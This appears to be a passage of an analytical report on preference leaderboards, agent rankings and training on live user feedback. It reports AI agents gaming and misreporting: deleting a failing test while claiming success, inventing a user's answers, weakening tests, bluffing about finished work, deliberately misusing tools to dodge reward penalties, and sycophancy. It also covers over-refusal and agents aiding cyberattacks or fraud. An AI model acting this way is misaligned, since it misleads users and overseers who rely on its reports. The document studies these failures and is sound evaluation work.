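Arena has collected votes since 2023, much longer than any trial of AI users has lasted, so AI companies have had time to adapt to it. Its records show what developers do once they care about winning votes, which is hard to study in an experiment.

### The two versions of Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of models whose parameters anyone could download. One of them, Maverick, debuted in second place on Arena, but the version ranked there was not the one Meta had released. Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental", and Arena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the entry's battles and then tested the released version, which ranked about 32nd.

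The fall of 30 places exaggerates the difference, because scores in the middle of the table are close together. Some of the difference may also have come from real usefulness in conversation. But when Arena later corrected its scores for emoji and cheerful tone, an experimental version of Llama 4 lost points, so its manner probably accounted for part of its appeal. People who downloaded Maverick because of its ranking got a model that voters liked much less.

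### Meta's 27 private tests

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how companies used the site. They combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the records came from data Arena had published. They also gathered about 5,800 battles from the site and recorded how the anonymous models identified themselves, which helped reveal models that companies were testing in secret.

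Eight of the 13 researchers worked for Cohere or its research lab, and Cohere's models compete on Arena. They began looking into the site after one of their models seemed to appear in too few battles. The site, then called LMArena, had a reputation to protect when it answered them, so neither side was neutral.

The best-known finding is that Meta tested 27 private versions in one month before it released Llama 4. A company that did this could see how every version scored, release the best one and never publish the other results. Singh and colleagues used simulations and real submissions to argue that this inflates a company's score. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the width of the bell curve from which the simulation drew scores, and that this width determines how large the advantage looks. In LMArena's own analysis, a company that tests 50 versions with 3,000 votes gains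 about 11 points, and the gain shrinks towards zero as new users vote on the released model.

The objection to the simulation is fair, but LMArena's figure of 11 points is roughly what luck alone would produce. A score based on 3,000 votes is typically off by about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 such scores would be about 14 points too high. LMArena's figure therefore seems to measure only the error in the winner's score, not any real differences between the versions. Even this error could matter near the top of the ranking, where 15 points separated first place from tenth in September 2026.

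Fresh votes remove the error, because the voters who happened to favour the winner during testing have no influence on the new votes, but they don't undo the company's choice of which version to release. Suppose the 27 versions really differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck adds an error of about 6 points to each score. The winner will score about 23 points above the average version. Fresh votes will remove about 6 of those points, and the other 17 will remain however many people vote, because voters really prefer that version.

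LMArena regards this as a good result. It argues that any lasting gain has to come from a substantial improvement in the model, and that a benchmark should help companies find their best versions. This is true if the best version is the one people like most, but that is the point in dispute. The votes can't show whether the 17 points came from better answers or more charming ones. Fresh votes wouldn't have exposed the customised Llama 4 either, since new visitors would presumably have liked it as much as the first ones did. People found the problem by comparing the model on the leaderboard with the one Meta had released.

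The two sides also disagreed about whether every company had the same opportunity. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that let a few favoured companies test many versions. LMArena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone, and that in 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. That comparison is less persuasive because Cohere had never tested privately until its researchers submitted models for Singh and colleagues' study. LMArena also promised in its reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every company may test several versions. Every company may already have been allowed to do so, but one reading the existing rules could easily have missed this.

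### Who receives the votes

Each battle also gives the companies involved information about what people ask and which answers they prefer. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable parameters had received a combined 29.7%. Another 41 fully open-source models had received a combined 8.9%. On some days, one large company's models appeared up to ten times as often as those of a non-profit such as the Allen Institute for AI.

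LMArena answered that open models accounted for 40.9% of the total and that the critics had left out well-known ones such as Llama. Most of this dispute is about which models count as "open". If the term includes every downloadable model, the critics' figures add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's. LMArena didn't deny showing some models more often. It said it favours the best models, whoever makes them, because this makes the site more pleasant to use.

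Arena still shows some models more often than others, and it says it reweights the votes so that this doesn't bias the scores. But reweighting doesn't even out how much data each company gets. A company with a popular model learns more about voters' tastes, which should help it make its next model popular too.

Singh and colleagues tested how much Arena data helps by training a model on mixtures containing different amounts of it. The model won 23.5% of comparisons on a test called ArenaHard when trained without Arena data, and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, a relative gain of 112%. LMArena called the claim unsupported, pointing out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI model as the judge, so the experiment didn't show that the data would raise a model's rank on the real leaderboard.

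Some support has since come from Arena itself. In October 2026 Arena announced that it had trained image generators on 5 million of its users' votes, together with rewards based on written criteria. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on the live image leaderboard, where people judge the images. The result may not apply to models that answer questions, and the written criteria may have contributed much of the gain. Still, training on Arena's votes probably does help a model win more of them.

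The last complaint was that Arena removed models without notice. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that Arena had stopped showing to voters, although it had officially listed only 47 as retired. Arena calculates scores partly by comparing models through the opponents they share. If it removes a model before the kinds of questions voters ask change, that model's score reflects the old questions, while its rivals' scores increasingly reflect the new ones. Of the models removed without notice, 64% were open, so open models were more likely to have unreliable scores. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly, and it now keeps a public list of them.

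### The rules and the money

Arena's rules of 30 April 2026 still allow companies to test several unreleased versions at once, if the site has capacity. Each version gets its own anonymous label, and Arena reports its results only to the company, which can withdraw the version partway through. If a model is already public, Arena finishes the test and publishes the score.

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to set a fixed limit on private versions, perhaps three at a time. Arena adopted neither proposal. Instead, it labels a score "preliminary" if it tested the model privately, and removes the label once enough people have voted on the model after release. This rule is broader than Arena's 2025 plan, which would have applied the label only if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The label addresses lucky scores, but it doesn't stop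 companies from choosing the most appealing version.

Arena also has a rule to prevent a repeat of what happened with Llama 4. A company that wants to list a model on the leaderboard before it is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. It must also publicly promise to release the model within two weeks of the score. If Arena finds that the two models differ, it removes the entry until it can test the released model.

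The rule makes the ranking more accurate, but it may do little for users. In 2025, Meta tuned a version of Maverick to win votes on Arena, and only Arena's visitors encountered that version. Under the new rule, a company that tunes a model for a high rank has to release that model to everyone. The company may also choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, which can change a model's manner without changing its parameters.

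Arena shares conversations from private tests with the companies involved to help them improve their models, so the same test can provide both a score for choosing between finished versions and material for training the next one.

By mid-2026, Arena's revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million, more than three times its level in December, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). The money comes from a service launched in September 2025 that sells AI companies and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. Investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October 2026, and the company said in its announcement that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026).

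Arena earns money from companies whose models it ranks, much as credit-rating agencies earn fees from the firms whose debt they rate. There is no evidence that a payment has changed a score, although Arena releases only a fraction of the votes that outsiders would need to check this. Even without favouritism, the business could affect AI development. Companies pay to learn which of their models Arena's users prefer and why, and this information is most useful to a company that intends to build what those users prefer.

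### What voters punish

A voter has little reason to reward a model for refusing. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025), Stefan Pasch analysed nearly 50,000 Arena comparisons and trained a classifier to recognise ethical refusals, which decline a request as harmful or improper, and technical refusals, which cite a lack of ability or information.

Ethical refusals won significantly less often than technical refusals, and less often than ordinary answers. Technical refusals also leave voters without an answer, so the lack of an answer was evidently not their only objection. Voters were more tolerant of ethical refusals when the request was highly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, and when the model explained its refusal in detail and addressed their specific request.

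Some of these votes were surely deserved, because models do refuse harmless requests, and a developer who never heard complaints about this would build a tiresome product. But only the person who made the request gets to vote. If someone asks for help with a scam, the intended victim has no say in which answer wins. So a developer who selects versions by votes alone will tend to reduce refusals, including some that protect people outside the conversation.

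In July 2026 Arena also launched a ranking based on both factual accuracy and preference, to account for factual errors that voters miss. Two weeks later it began publishing automatic scores for new models that didn't yet have enough votes. That September, however, Arena reported that AI judges are biased toward their own responses, preferring them 70% more often than people do.

### Scoring what agents do

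Votes are even less informative about agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. A user can read two short answers in a minute, but an agent may run dozens of commands and write a thousand lines of code before it reports back. On 4 June 2026, Arena launched Agent Arena, a ranking based on what happens during agents' sessions.

Users bring their own work, and Arena picks the model that does it at random. In one week, Arena recorded 160,480 tasks, of which writing code was the largest category at 17.5%. The calculation compares each model with the average:

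effect of a model = average outcome of its sessions − average outcome across all models

If users marked 70% of one model's tasks as successes and the average across models was 62%, the effect would be 8 percentage points. The comparison is fair because the model is chosen at random, so a model can get easier tasks only by luck. Arena gives recent sessions more weight. It calculates the effect separately for each kind of outcome, of which the first ranking used five, and averages the results.

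| Signal | What counted in a model's favour in June 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's final click on the task was "approve" | User's opinion |
| Praise and complaint | The user praised the work more often than they complained | User's opinion |
| Steerability | After a correction, the user accepted the fix | User's opinion |
| Bash recovery | The agent needed few further commands after one failed | Computer's output |
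| Tool hallucination | The agent never called a tool that didn't exist | Computer's output |

Three of the five signals still depend on whether the user is pleased. They are better than a vote on two short answers in one respect, because someone who spends an hour on a project may discover that the code doesn't run, but they are no better if the user can't tell that something is wrong. Arena noticed in these sessions that agents sometimes left part of a job undone and presented the result as complete. It called this "bluffing", and a user who is fooled by it will click "approve".

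Signals based on behaviour can also reward the wrong thing, as Arena soon found. Suppose one agent makes ten mistakes and fixes nine after the user complains, while another makes two and fixes one. The original steerability score would have given the first agent 90% and the second 50%, although the second caused much less trouble. Arena changed the calculation on 30 September to cover every turn it can judge and to give credit for getting things right the first time. Two weeks later it replaced the bash signal for a similar reason. The old version covered only sessions where a command had failed, so an agent that made no errors got no credit. It also counted any later successful command as a recovery, even one unrelated to the failure.

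Arena found these flaws within about four months and announced the corrections. A company that had already used the old steerability score to choose a model might have picked the one that needed more correcting.

### The Alignment Index

In October 2026 Arena began to rank agents by how often they do things that users would object to if they knew. The Arena Alignment Index, which Arena introduced on 8 October, compared 27 models across 90,000 real sessions and looked for signs of three failures:

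- **Unauthorised action:** the agent does something the user didn't ask for, such as deleting files without permission.
- **False attribution:** the agent credits a statement or fact to the wrong source.
- **Deceptive completion:** the agent claims to have finished something it hasn't, or to have run checks that it never performed.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models. Newer generations did better than older ones, but even the leading models sometimes failed in important ways. IT之家 reported that several OpenAI models were near the top, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

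Claude Fable's position is interesting because models in that series have led Arena's other rankings. Claude Fable 5 was first for text in September, and Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) put a later model, Claude Fable 5.2, 107 points ahead of its nearest rival in November. The versions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the model people like best, or the one that codes best, need not be the one that most reliably stays within its instructions. By November, Arena listed alignment beside coding, tool use and its other agent rankings. This gives companies a reason to compete on alignment, whereas votes alone did so only when users noticed a failure.

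In December, Arena tested how agents handle dangerous requests, which a model may lose votes for refusing. *Arena首份智能体安全榜*, by the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026), reported that Arena selected 735 requests from 180,000 real conversations, all involving cyberattacks, fraud or invasions of privacy. It gave each request to 15 models with downloadable parameters, five times per model, on computers cut off from the internet. Other AI models judged whether the agent had helped.

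The agents helped in about 15% of runs on average. The rate ranged from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash, a Chinese model. MiniMax's agent complied with 68.3% of the requests at least once in five tries. If it had been equally likely to comply with every request on every try, that figure would have been about 95%, so the agent seems to have been consistently willing to help with some requests and not others.

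Agents that began by using a tool went on to comply 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that first replied in words. In 29.5% of cases, an agent took some action before refusing, so someone judging only the final message would have seen a proper refusal. Arena calls this ranking a preview, and it doesn't yet cover GPT, Claude or Gemini.

### Agents that oversell their work

Other organisations have also looked for these failures, which helps in checking Arena's account. Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for examining AI systems, studied 8,600 real coding sessions (Zhang, 2026, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*). It measured overselling (giving the user too favourable a picture of the work) and monitor evasion (weakening tests or reviews without permission).

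In one session, an agent had to convert a set of tests to a new format. When it couldn't get one test to pass, it deleted that test and reported that the tests had been converted. In another session, the tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned 16 empty replies. The agent made up an answer to each question and saved the answers as the user's decisions, which baffled the user when they found them.

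In SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions, the study found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%. Behaviour counted as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code to a live product. A programmer who ran 20 sessions a day would encounter severe overselling about every three days. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.1% and 0.0%. The gap could be due to different tasks, different models or more careful users. Because the rates differ so much, no single figure describes how often agents mislead people.

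An AI model, Claude Opus 5, judged the cases using detailed written criteria. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then tried to rebut each "severe" verdict, and people checked the cases where the two disagreed. These precautions mainly guard against false alarms. The second model reviewed only the cases that the first had flagged, so it could not find any that the first had missed, and the true rates may be somewhat higher.

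Zhang warns against using the results to compare models, because the tasks were not randomly assigned and each model handled a different set. Agent Arena's random assignment avoids that problem. However, Transluce published its full criteria and examples of its judgements, so readers can check what the figures count.

*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December, uses staged tests instead of real sessions. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. This broadly agrees with the Alignment Index, where both companies also did well. Staged tests give every model the same opportunities to cheat, but they also make it easier for a model to recognise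 that it is being tested, a problem that real sessions largely avoid.

### From a log to a goal

A log of an agent's session records every command and its result, which is much more than a voter sees, so an investigator can compare what the agent did with what it told the user. The criteria in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* are based on whether a reasonable user would come away with a false picture when an accurate one was available to the agent. They don't require the agent to have lied on purpose. An agent that has learned to end every job with a cheerful summary can oversell its work as badly as one that is trying to deceive.

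Some logs include the agent's written reasoning, which gives better evidence. If an agent writes in its reasoning that a test failed and then tells the user that everything passed, misunderstanding is not a plausible explanation. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR found elements of both overreach and deception in 25 of them. Because METR collects known incidents and not a random sample, the catalogue can't show how common such behaviour is, but it makes it hard to attribute every false report to carelessness.

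Even then, the motive is uncertain. An agent that hides a failed test might be seeking the user's approval, a high score from an imagined grader, or the quickest way to finish, and the log would look much the same in each case. Højmark's method could help distinguish these motives, but it requires researchers to control what the agent believes about its grader, and they can rarely do that with logs from ordinary use.

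Good behaviour is just as ambiguous. If companies start choosing versions by the Alignment Index, they will favour both honest agents and agents that behave well only because they have learned that graders check. The difference will matter only in work that nobody checks.

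## What happened when companies trained on live user feedback

Visitors to Arena know that they are judging models, while people who use a commercial chatbot mostly want an answer or companionship. Chatbot users still leave evidence of what they like when they click a thumb or a heart, ask for a different reply, or come back the next day. Several companies have trained models on these signals, and the best-documented case is an update that OpenAI withdrew within days.

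### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024, and OpenAI released five major updates to it over the following year. OpenAI later said that its engineers built them by testing many small changes to the training recipe separately, combining the promising ones, and evaluating the result. During reinforcement learning, the reward drew on several signals, including whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked it, and whether it followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

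The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had good reason to think this would help, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also included changes to ChatGPT's memory and more recent training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes they together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

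A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 10 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 4 points in favour of the flattering one. With any one change, the honest answer still wins by 6 points, so engineers who test the changes separately see nothing wrong. With all three, the flattering answer wins by 2 points, and training makes it more common. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

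The automatic tests generally looked good, and the users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although its researchers had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI chose to trust the users' reaction over the testers' unease and released the update, which it later described as the wrong call.

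OpenAI began rolling out the new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from OpenAI, blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

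OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, give hands-on testing more weight, and let volunteers try some models early. It also said it would block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good. This last promise matters most because the next fault may be something other than sycophancy that nobody has thought to measure.

### How return visits counted

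The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about the episode. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that engineers made many candidates for the April update and kept a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred the answers of one candidate, called HH, and were more likely to return each day.

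The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user, and employees set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. The company released HH anyway. HH did well on both measures, even though users might have been expected to return less often to a model whose flattery was pleasant but useless.

OpenAI's most vocal users hated HH once it was public. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The backlash doesn't necessarily contradict the A/B test, which averaged over users who mostly never complain in public. People comparing absurd answers online could also see a pattern that someone reading a single compliment would miss.

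OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March, but GG was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. The company kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. In Eicher's simulation, harmful beliefs likewise survived and spread because the models that held them scored well on other things.

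GG came before the update that added the thumbs reward, so that reward can't be the whole explanation. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had already been training GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of responses (*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, reproduced by Low, 2025). ChatGPT collected millions of these choices a day. Early versions trained heavily on them hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on Arena. Some employees warned that relying too much on such signals could make the model unsafe. Much of this comes from anonymous sources, but OpenAI also says in its own account that favourable user data outweighed the testers' doubts.

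### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". Many users found the new model cold, and some said they had lost a friend. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* observed that the AI industry had mostly judged new models by test scores and paid little attention to how replacing one would affect people who used it for companionship. OpenAI soon gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again. One user told OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, that people's bonds with the model should count "as a measure of success".

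OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users chose it each day, according to OpenAI's retirement notice (2026). That figure understates its appeal, because only paying users could choose it and had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. A later Journal article, carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, estimated that 0.1% could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, including one that called for Altman to be retired instead of the model. Others tried to build their own replacements, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

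Some of these people had serious reasons. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, says GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt and later inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. But OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they were retiring the model partly because they found it hard to contain its potential for harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Altman said that some users loved GPT-4o and that it was causing others harm "that they really didn't want".

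None of this shows how often the model helped or harmed people. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but it did not compare them with similar people who didn't use a chatbot. Estrella's experience also lacks a comparison. The best evidence on the models themselves comes from a team at Common Sense Media and Stanford, which found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns in long conversations. The users who protested were therefore asking for a model that did worse on at least one important measure of safety.

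The protests are strong evidence of how much people wanted GPT-4o, but poor evidence of its overall effect, because they leave out anyone the model harmed so badly that they stopped using it. Admirers valued its tendency to affirm their feelings, which critics blame for encouraging delusions. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm models made people want more AI companionship but did not improve their wellbeing.

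Courts may eventually examine whether AI caused users' crises. In early 2026 a California judge combined 13 lawsuits over users who killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. Lawyers for the victims allege that engagement came before safety in GPT-4o. On 14 October eight state attorneys general filed further suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the claims resemble those Meta settled in August over teenagers' use of social media. Two days after the states filed, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. These are allegations, and OpenAI has said it is unclear how far AI causes such crises.

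### Longer conversations and more hearts

Chai runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried to make these chatbots better at holding people's attention by training reward models on users' behavior. One model predicted whether the user would keep talking, and another predicted whether the user would accept a reply without asking for a new one. The chatbot wrote four replies to each message and showed the user the one with the highest score, so the method changed which replies people saw without changing the chatbot's parameters.

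The researchers tested these reward models on separate groups of new users for 30 days. The model that predicted whether people would keep talking made conversations 23.6% longer than they were without a reward model and raised the share of users active on day 30 by 12.1%. The model that predicted whether people would accept a reply lengthened conversations by only 3.6% but raised day-30 use by 24.7%, so a company comparing the two by conversation length would have picked the one that did less to bring people back. Combining the two goals raised day-30 use by 30.3%.

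Irvine and colleagues treated engagement as the purpose of a social chatbot and didn't measure whether people were better off. A lonely user who came back on day 30 would have counted the same whether they returned because the chatbot had helped or because it had become hard to stop.

Meta tried a different signal in its general assistant, Meta AI, where users can put a heart on a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict hearts. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the assistant, none trained to get hearts, had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in heart use that Meta saw in live tests. The team then trained three new versions, each with a different weight on predicted hearts but the same weights on helpfulness and safety.

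| Weight on hearts | Hearts in the live test | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often put a heart on a friendly goodbye, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The trained models learned to say goodbye more and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes answered a string of gibberish by repeatedly saying goodbye. Chai's reward encouraged its chatbot to prolong conversations and Meta's encouraged its models to end them, but neither company knew which was better for the user.

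The hearts did increase, so the reward model was right about what people would click. The problem was using clicks as the goal. Only about one reply in 1,000 received a heart originally, so a 28% increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies, while the helpfulness score fell by 16% on average. A small number of people clicking hearts, mostly in emotional conversations, can change how a model talks to everyone.

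Han and colleagues also found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones and sometimes penalised justified refusals. They preferred the lower-weight version, which had no obvious fault, although its gain in hearts could plausibly have been anywhere from 1% to 19%. They recommend using predicted hearts in release decisions only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

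### Suggestions that programmers keep

Live feedback has worked better in programming tools. Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab feature suggests the programmer's next change, and the programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trained the feature on these decisions. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance that the programmer will accept is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

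0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.15, while one with a 10% chance earns −0.15. The model earns the most reward by making no suggestion when the chance is below 25%. After training, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate rose 28%. Programmers would therefore have accepted roughly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions.

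Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report training a new version on users' responses as often as every five hours. In a live test, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The new version was also 10.3% faster, which may account for part of the improvement; at Chai, adding a one-second delay had shortened conversations by 3%.

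Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Cursor at first discarded any example where the agent used a tool incorrectly, so the agent learned to do this deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward in both cases.

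The Composer team argues that cheating is harder to get away with when real users provide the reward, because users are trying to get something done. Each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". That is plausible when the cheating leaves a programmer with broken code, but much less so for flattery, because a flattered user may reward it. Even at Cursor, it was the company's own monitoring that revealed the problem with clarifying questions.

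GitHub originally optimised Copilot, its coding assistant, for a simpler measure, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour short, simple suggestions, which are easy to accept but save little work. GitHub also began counting how many of the accepted characters stayed in the code, and its next model raised that number by 20%. An early attempt at reinforcement learning had instead produced too much text, filling the code with unnecessary comments, so GitHub added a penalty for them.

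Keeping suggested code is better evidence of its quality than accepting it, because the programmer has had time to run it. It still isn't proof, as a security flaw can stay in a program for years because nobody has noticed it.

### Using unhappy users to find faults

OpenAI has also used people's reactions to look for mistakes without training the model to improve those reactions. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how AI models searched past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user was becoming upset or frustrated, looked for anything ChatGPT had done to cause this, and grouped similar problems.

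In one conversation, ChatGPT promised to work in the background and deliver a finished product later, which it couldn't do. The user waited for hours. In another, a user asked for a spreadsheet command to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether to delete whole rows. ChatGPT's command deleted entire rows, and the user lost everything. The second mistake would have been hard to find without the user's reply, because the command matched one possible meaning of an ambiguous request.

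Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec. Sheahan doesn't give the underlying rates, but if 2% of ordinary conversations contained a violation, so would about 4% of those in which the mood worsened. In the other 96%, something else would have upset the user, such as hearing an unwelcome truth. Worsening mood is therefore good enough for choosing which conversations to examine, but it would be a very bad basis for reward, because most of the penalties would fall on conversations with no violation and the model could avoid them by never upsetting anyone. Sheahan says OpenAI does not use mood as a training target.

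The method could also reveal gaps in the written rules. One user asked ChatGPT to polish a message begging someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. ChatGPT complied, which probably didn't violate the Model Spec, although the request may have broken OpenAI's separate rules for users. Only this one of Sheahan's seven examples probably fell outside the Model Spec, so the evidence that the method finds violations that tests missed is stronger than the evidence that it finds harms the rules never covered.

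The method's main weakness is that contented users don't trigger a search. Someone who enjoys being told a bad business plan is brilliant shows no worsening mood, so the method would probably have missed much of what was wrong with HH. It did detect differences between later models. The AI judges found fewer untrue statements from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, but more problems with GPT-5's conversational tone, which fits what users had complained about.

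### Waiting longer and saying no

After the April episode, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Measuring satisfaction later helps if users have learned by then whether the model served them well, as programmers do when they run the code. People who use the model for conversation may never learn this, and some GPT-4o users were still devoted to it when OpenAI retired it. Training for long-term satisfaction can therefore reward attachment as easily as good advice, unless the company also checks what happened to the users.

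Someone also needs the power to reject a version that users like. In April 2025 the expert testers could raise doubts but could not stop the release. But experts with that power can mistake their own taste for users' interests. Some complaints about GPT-5's manner were not requests for flattery, and OpenAI later promised to make its models less preachy and overcautious.

Commercial pressure makes a veto harder to use. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and OpenAI set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said ChatGPT should top Arena, according to the Journal article reproduced by Low. OpenAI replied that it balances user feedback with expert review and had adjusted its training so that this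 feedback would not have too much influence.

Some of OpenAI's systems do combine the two kinds of evidence. GPT-5 includes a router that decides whether a question needs a quick answer or longer reasoning. OpenAI trains the router on which responses people prefer, when they switch models, and measured correctness. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much each signal counts or which versions its testers have stopped, so outsiders can't tell whether the veto it promised would now prevent the release of another version like HH.

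## Benchmarks, checkable tasks and the limits of preference selection as a route to advanced AI

OpenAI kept GG, a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, because it did better than earlier versions at maths, science and coding. Developers usually measure such abilities with benchmarks. Flattery doesn't raise a model's score on a multiple-choice test, and a developer can run the test on every snapshot of a model without paying raters.

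A benchmark helps a developer choose between models only while their scores clearly differ. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions published in 2020, no longer separates the leading models. According to Understanding AI, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that knows every subject perfectly should score around 93%, and could score much higher only by reproducing the answer key's mistakes. Companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores and switched to harder tests, but these may also soon stop separating the leading models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

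### Safety scores that rise with ability

More capable models tend to do better on almost any test, including tests meant to measure something else. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how far this explains scores on safety benchmarks. The researchers collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, such as school maths and medical questions, and combined them into a single capability score, weighted so that the models differed on it as much as possible. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation across the 12 tests. The researchers then checked how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

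Two of those benchmarks, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, measured alignment with human preferences. Their scores had correlations with capability of 78.7% and 62.1% respectively, and correlated about as strongly with training compute. A company could therefore improve its "alignment" results by training a larger model and advertise this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

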